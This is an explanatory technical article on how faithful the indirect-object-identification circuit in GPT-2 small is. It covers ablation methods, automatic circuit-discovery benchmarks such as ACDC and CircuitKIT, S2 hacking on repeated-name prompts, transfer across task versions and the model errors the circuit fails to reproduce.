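Claims about how much the circuit explains are more vulnerable to a change of method. The 87% faithfulness score holds for mean ablation of whole heads at specified positions, with a small reference set. The circuit also explains only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when it is about to output one.

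### Comparing the circuit with random ones

To judge whether the IOI circuit's faithfulness score is good, Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until they reached a chosen size. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, probably because even circuits that large miss some important connections. So although the IOI circuit failed their three strict tests, it is clearly not an arbitrary part of the model.

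One of the strict tests measures how often the circuit gets a higher logit difference than the model. An equivalent circuit should do so on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit's logit difference was higher on 24% of prompts, and those of the other three circuits from trained models were higher on only 3% to 10%.

One test ablated connections and took the replacement values from individual three-name prompts. In Miller and colleagues' version with averages and specified positions, the median faithfulness score was above 100%, so the circuit must have outperformed the full model on more than half of the prompts. The choice of method therefore affects whether the circuit usually performs worse or better than the full model.

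Shi and colleagues also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model. This did more damage than removing the same number of random connections, but also more than removing everything, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found that the heads outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, which may explain this. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation. They conclude that researchers can't judge a circuit by knockout damage alone.

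Researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections without changing its faithfulness much. As they removed more, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to complications such as the negative name mover heads.

### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers who develop automatic methods for finding circuits need known circuits to test them on, and many use this one. Conmy and colleagues did so for a method they call ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole model $G$ and works backward from the output, trying to remove one connection at a time. If $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that connection, ACDC removes the connection for good when

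$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On 50 prompts from a single template, ACDC found nine heads, all of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit and some of which are name mover heads. It missed the negative name mover heads. With a much lower threshold it found them too, but it then kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections and included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11, which are not among that circuit's 26 heads. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of matching the model's predictions, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. This is expected, because those heads lower the logit difference.

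They also measured how well ACDC separates the circuit's connections from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.869 with replacement values from three-name prompts but only 0.539 with zeros. This may be because Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching from three-name prompts, so that, by Miller and colleagues' argument, a search using zeros is looking for the solution to a different task.

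The circuit that Conmy and colleagues used as ground truth is partly a reconstruction. Wang and colleagues' diagram connects classes of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned it into 1,041 connections by joining every head in one class to every head in the next and adding the MLPs. In their setup, this circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11. They warn that hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones, and they describe their ground truth as "not 100% reliable".

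Researchers still use the same test on newer methods. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six of these methods on GPT-2 small and counted how many of 15 heads from the original circuit were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components. They also scored each method's circuit for faithfulness, once by patching and once by setting everything outside the circuit to zero.

| Method | How it judges components | Known heads found (of 15) | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
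|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | estimates the effect of patching from a gradient | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | averages gradients along a straight path between two prompts | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | averages gradients along a path adapted to the model | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | removes connections one at a time | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | learns which components it can mask | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
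| CD-T | tracks the relevant part of each activation | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The three gradient methods mostly found name mover heads and S-inhibition heads. This supports the importance of these two classes, because the methods rank components by their estimated effect on the logit difference and use no description of what a name mover head is. ACDC did poorly here, but Seth and colleagues attribute this to forcing its set of connections into a fixed number of components. ACDC selected every head in layer 10, so even if head 10.0 is one of its two hits, that hit would mean little.

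EAP-GP found the most known heads, but its circuit kept only 22% of the behaviour under zero ablation. CD-T found none of the known heads, and its circuit kept all of the behaviour. These results don't quite establish Seth and colleagues' conclusion that a circuit can be faithful without containing the known heads, because they counted known heads among the top 15 components but scored faithfulness with about 109 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs (70%) in place. CD-T's larger set may well include the name mover heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in every version of their circuit and never ranked against the heads.

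*IBCircuit* (2026), which introduced one of the methods in the table, also first tests whether its method can reproduce circuits from earlier work, with IOI as one of its two tasks. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls Wang and colleagues' circuit the "ground-truth" and measures what share of it each method recovers. Its own method, which learns which components matter and what kind of role each plays, recovered about as much as ordinary activation patching and much more than other methods that learn a mask.

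Zheng and colleagues also tested circuits in the opposite way from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. Removing their circuit of about 76 components reduced accuracy by 96%, while removing a circuit of about 39 components found by activation patching reduced it by 71%. The larger drop doesn't show that their components are better chosen, because their circuit is almost twice as large. A high score on this test also doesn't mean that the circuit could do the task alone.

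*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer key to test descriptions of what the heads do, rather than which heads matter. The researchers gave an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six known circuits. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments and examined attention patterns, then described the component's role. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with those published by human researchers. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

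Haklay and colleagues doubt that agreement with human descriptions is a good test, partly because those descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. For example, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in another model's IOI circuit a previous token head, but on 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Haklay and colleagues don't report a similar failure for GPT-2 small's name mover heads, but the example shows that a role assigned to a head on one kind of prompt may not hold on others.

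An agent can also agree with published results because it has memorised them. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the results for at least one of the six tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial cues. Wang and colleagues' paper is widely cited, so an agent that calls 9.9 a name mover head may have read this rather than discovered it. As a first step towards a test that doesn't need a known answer, Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether components with the same description can replace each other in the model.

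## What do the heads do when both names are repeated?

The three-step algorithm drops every name that occurs more than once and outputs the name that is left. No name is left if both occur twice, as they do when we insert "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the Mary and John sentence. Most readers would still answer "Mary", because John is giving the drink away, and GPT-2 small also predicts "Mary", with about 89% confidence.

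When both names are repeated, the task's definition still gives "Mary" as the answer, but the algorithm gives none. A model that followed the algorithm strictly should therefore score the two names about equally and prefer the wrong one about half the time.

### Repeating the indirect object

Wang and colleagues used this gap to design prompts on which the model should do badly. Before the last clause, they added a sentence about the indirect object that doesn't affect who gives what to whom, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". As a control, they used the same sentences with the subject's name, so that John appeared three times and Mary once.

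| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence alone doesn't confuse the model. Repeating Mary removes about two thirds of the logit difference and makes the model prefer the wrong name about 33 times as often. Still, the model prefers the right name on more than three quarters of these prompts. Repetition clearly counts against a name, but the model must also have some way to tell two repeated names apart.

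On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of Mary as well as to S2. This can't happen on ordinary or three-name prompts, which mention Mary only once or not at all. Wang and colleagues did not work out the mechanism. They also concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

### Why the circuit does better than the model

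In 2024, researchers ran both the full model and the 26-head circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times:

| Mentions of IO | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

A faithful circuit should get worse when the model does, but this one improves as the model declines. (The model's score for two mentions is higher than the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured, probably because the prompts differ.)

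The reason is how the knockout treats token positions. The circuit includes each head only at certain positions. The previous token heads are active at the token after S1, the duplicate token and induction heads at S2, and all the other heads at END. Everywhere else, the knockout replaces a head's output with its average over prompts that don't repeat a name. In the example with two mentions of Mary, this has the following consequences:

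1. At the second "Mary", heads in the full model attend back to the first "Mary" and signal that the name is a repeat. In the circuit, every head's output at this position is an average, so the signal is missing. The MLPs still run there, but they can't read earlier words to replace it.
2. At S2, the duplicate token and induction heads signal that "John" is a repeat. This happens in both the model and the circuit.
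3. At END, the S-inhibition heads in the full model can pick up a repeat signal from the second "Mary" and another from S2. In the circuit, only S2 has one.
4. The name mover heads in the full model therefore receive conflicting instructions, while those in the circuit are told only to avoid John. They attend more to Mary and copy that name.

Suppose that both names start with an attention score of 4, and that the S-inhibition heads lower John's score by 3 and Mary's by 2. The scores are then 1 and 2, and Mary gets 73% of the attention that goes to the two names. If the signal against Mary is missing, the scores are 1 and 4, and Mary gets 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

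This effect is known as S2 hacking. The circuit does well because its definition specifies which word is the subject's second mention and lets the model detect repetition only there. The full model has to determine which of the two repeats matters. Testing only whether the circuit solves the task on these prompts would therefore make it look very good, even though it no longer describes the model.

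S2 hacking doesn't fully explain why the circuit scores higher with three mentions than with two. One possibility is that each extra "Mary" gives the name mover heads another place to copy the right name from, and no signal directs their attention away from it.

### When the repeated name is incidental

A second mention can also do much less harm. An informal test in 2026 compared prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions in which the park was called "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts.

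Repeating "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average (p = 0.0024). The share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt out of 128. The drops had a standard deviation of 0.84, so if they were roughly normally distributed, the logit difference rose in almost 40% of the pairs.

The drop was small even though the duplicate token heads responded to the repetition. At the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they put between 0.53 and 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", about as much as they put on the first mention of a repeated subject. In the Cedar Park version, the figure was 0.001 or less. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2, although two shifted a good deal towards the park. The name mover heads still attended mostly to the indirect object.

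So GPT-2 small can detect that a name is a repeat without suppressing it much. One explanation is that the duplicate token heads mark every repeat and the S-inhibition heads then select mainly the one at S2. This would also fit the larger drop that Wang and colleagues found, since the S-inhibition heads may attend more to a second "Mary" that is the subject of its own sentence than to one in the name of a park. But the test with the parks used no patching, so it shows where the heads attended without establishing which of them kept the model's answer correct.

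The average drop of 0.23 could also combine two larger effects that mostly cancel. The second "Mary" may trigger some suppression, but it also gives the name mover heads another copy of the right name. The negative name mover heads shifted their attention towards the park much more than the name mover heads did. The negative heads usually attend to words that the model is already predicting, so a second "Mary" may give them another match. Some of the drop could come from these heads rather than from S-inhibition.

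Evidence from other models also suggests that detecting a repeated name is separate from suppressing it. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) tracked IOI accuracy through 15 training runs in two model families and found that it first falls below chance and then recovers. During this dip, Pythia-160M got only 41% of IOI prompts right, yet a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from the model's internal state at S2 whether the name was a repeat. The same kind of classifier reached about 89% before any training, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks.

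A patching experiment gives stronger evidence. Replacing S2 with a name that wasn't a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip but lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery. Repetition therefore made the models favour the repeated name early in training and avoid it later. The models have to learn how to respond to a repeated name separately from learning to detect it.

### Does the circuit generalise?

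The researchers who described S2 hacking argue that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. To account for the prompts with repeated names, they only had to add connections between heads already in the circuit, 10 for two mentions of the indirect object and 20 for three. The same name mover heads carried the answer to the output. The increase of ten connections per extra mention is what one would expect if the same heads do the same job at each new position.

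On the other hand, the model succeeds on prompts where the algorithm has no answer, so the algorithm is at best an incomplete description of what the model does. The same evidence supports both conclusions because the circuit and the algorithm are different claims. The description of which heads matter and what each one does, which is the circuit, holds up fairly well on these prompts. But the algorithm is the rule that the heads carry out together, and "drop every name that occurs more than once" is too simple. "Output the name that occurs least often" doesn't work either, since the model still prefers Mary when that name occurs three times and John only twice. The task's own definition gives the right answer but doesn't explain why repeating Mary does any harm.

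It is also easier to show that a circuit generalises if one may add connections to it after seeing where it fails. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used a stricter test, in which a circuit found on one version of a task has to work unchanged on another. They wrote seven versions of the IOI task. Across their four tasks, versions differed in complexity (such as two people or three), syntax (such as active or passive) or subject matter. For each version they used an automatic method to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on version $i$, and $f_j$ is a circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from version $j$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

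$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f_j(C_j) - f_j(C_i).$$

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if this loss was larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They compared seven pairs of IOI versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in the seventh, neither did.

This standard is demanding because a circuit can work fairly well and still fail if it does measurably worse than one made for the purpose. Two circuits can also differ in their connections while using the same name mover heads, so the result doesn't show that other heads copy the name. Transfer in one direction may just mean that one circuit contains most of the other. Still, the result is evidence against treating the IOI circuit as a general mechanism for picking out the indirect object.

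Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it mixes different mechanisms. When they searched for a single circuit on prompts from two unrelated tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box, the circuit they found was about as faithful to each task as one found on that task alone. Between 88% and 99% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Researchers who combined ordinary and repeated-name prompts in one data set could therefore find a circuit faithful to both without learning whether the model treats them the same way.

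### The circuit also misses errors on ordinary prompts

A knockout can remove what misleads the model even when only one name is repeated. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Since there are only two names, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%.

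If these errors were close calls reversed by small random disturbances, the circuit should reproduce around half of them, but it reproduces far fewer. The gap also remained when Zhang and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers with similar margins between the two names. The result also depends on the ablation method, as the faithfulness score does. With resample ablation, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but it agreed with only 91.2% of the model's right answers.

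Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that, when added to the circuit at particular positions, would make it reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of head and position and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of the errors and the extended one 169, while agreement on the prompts that the model got right fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors, compared with 75% for the chosen ones. Giving the original circuit a constant bias towards the subject's name reproduced just 20%. The added heads therefore supply information about particular prompts, not just a general bias towards the wrong name.

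Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 recovered errors through two routes that both end at the name mover heads. In the first, information about the object changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name at S2. Zhang and colleagues patched the resulting change in the S-inhibition heads' output into the queries of the name mover heads and their negative and backup counterparts, leaving the keys and values unchanged. The original circuit then chose the subject on 120 of the 137 prompts.

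They also replaced the added heads' input from the object with the input those heads would have received from the word "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to" for those heads only. This restored the right answer on 107 prompts, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they repeated the replacement with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed. The object therefore affects the choice of name largely through the S-inhibition heads, though Zhang and colleagues could not determine which property of the object matters.

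In the second route, five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) change the representation of the indirect object's name at its own position, which changes the keys that the name mover heads read. Restoring these keys alone brought back 35 of the errors, while restoring the keys at other positions brought back none. The changed keys make the name mover heads attend less to the correct name and the negative name mover heads attend more to it. So these keys can make some names harder to retrieve than others, even though they can't carry information about who will give the drink. This might help explain why the failures Mehta counted cluster around particular names, such as Lisa.
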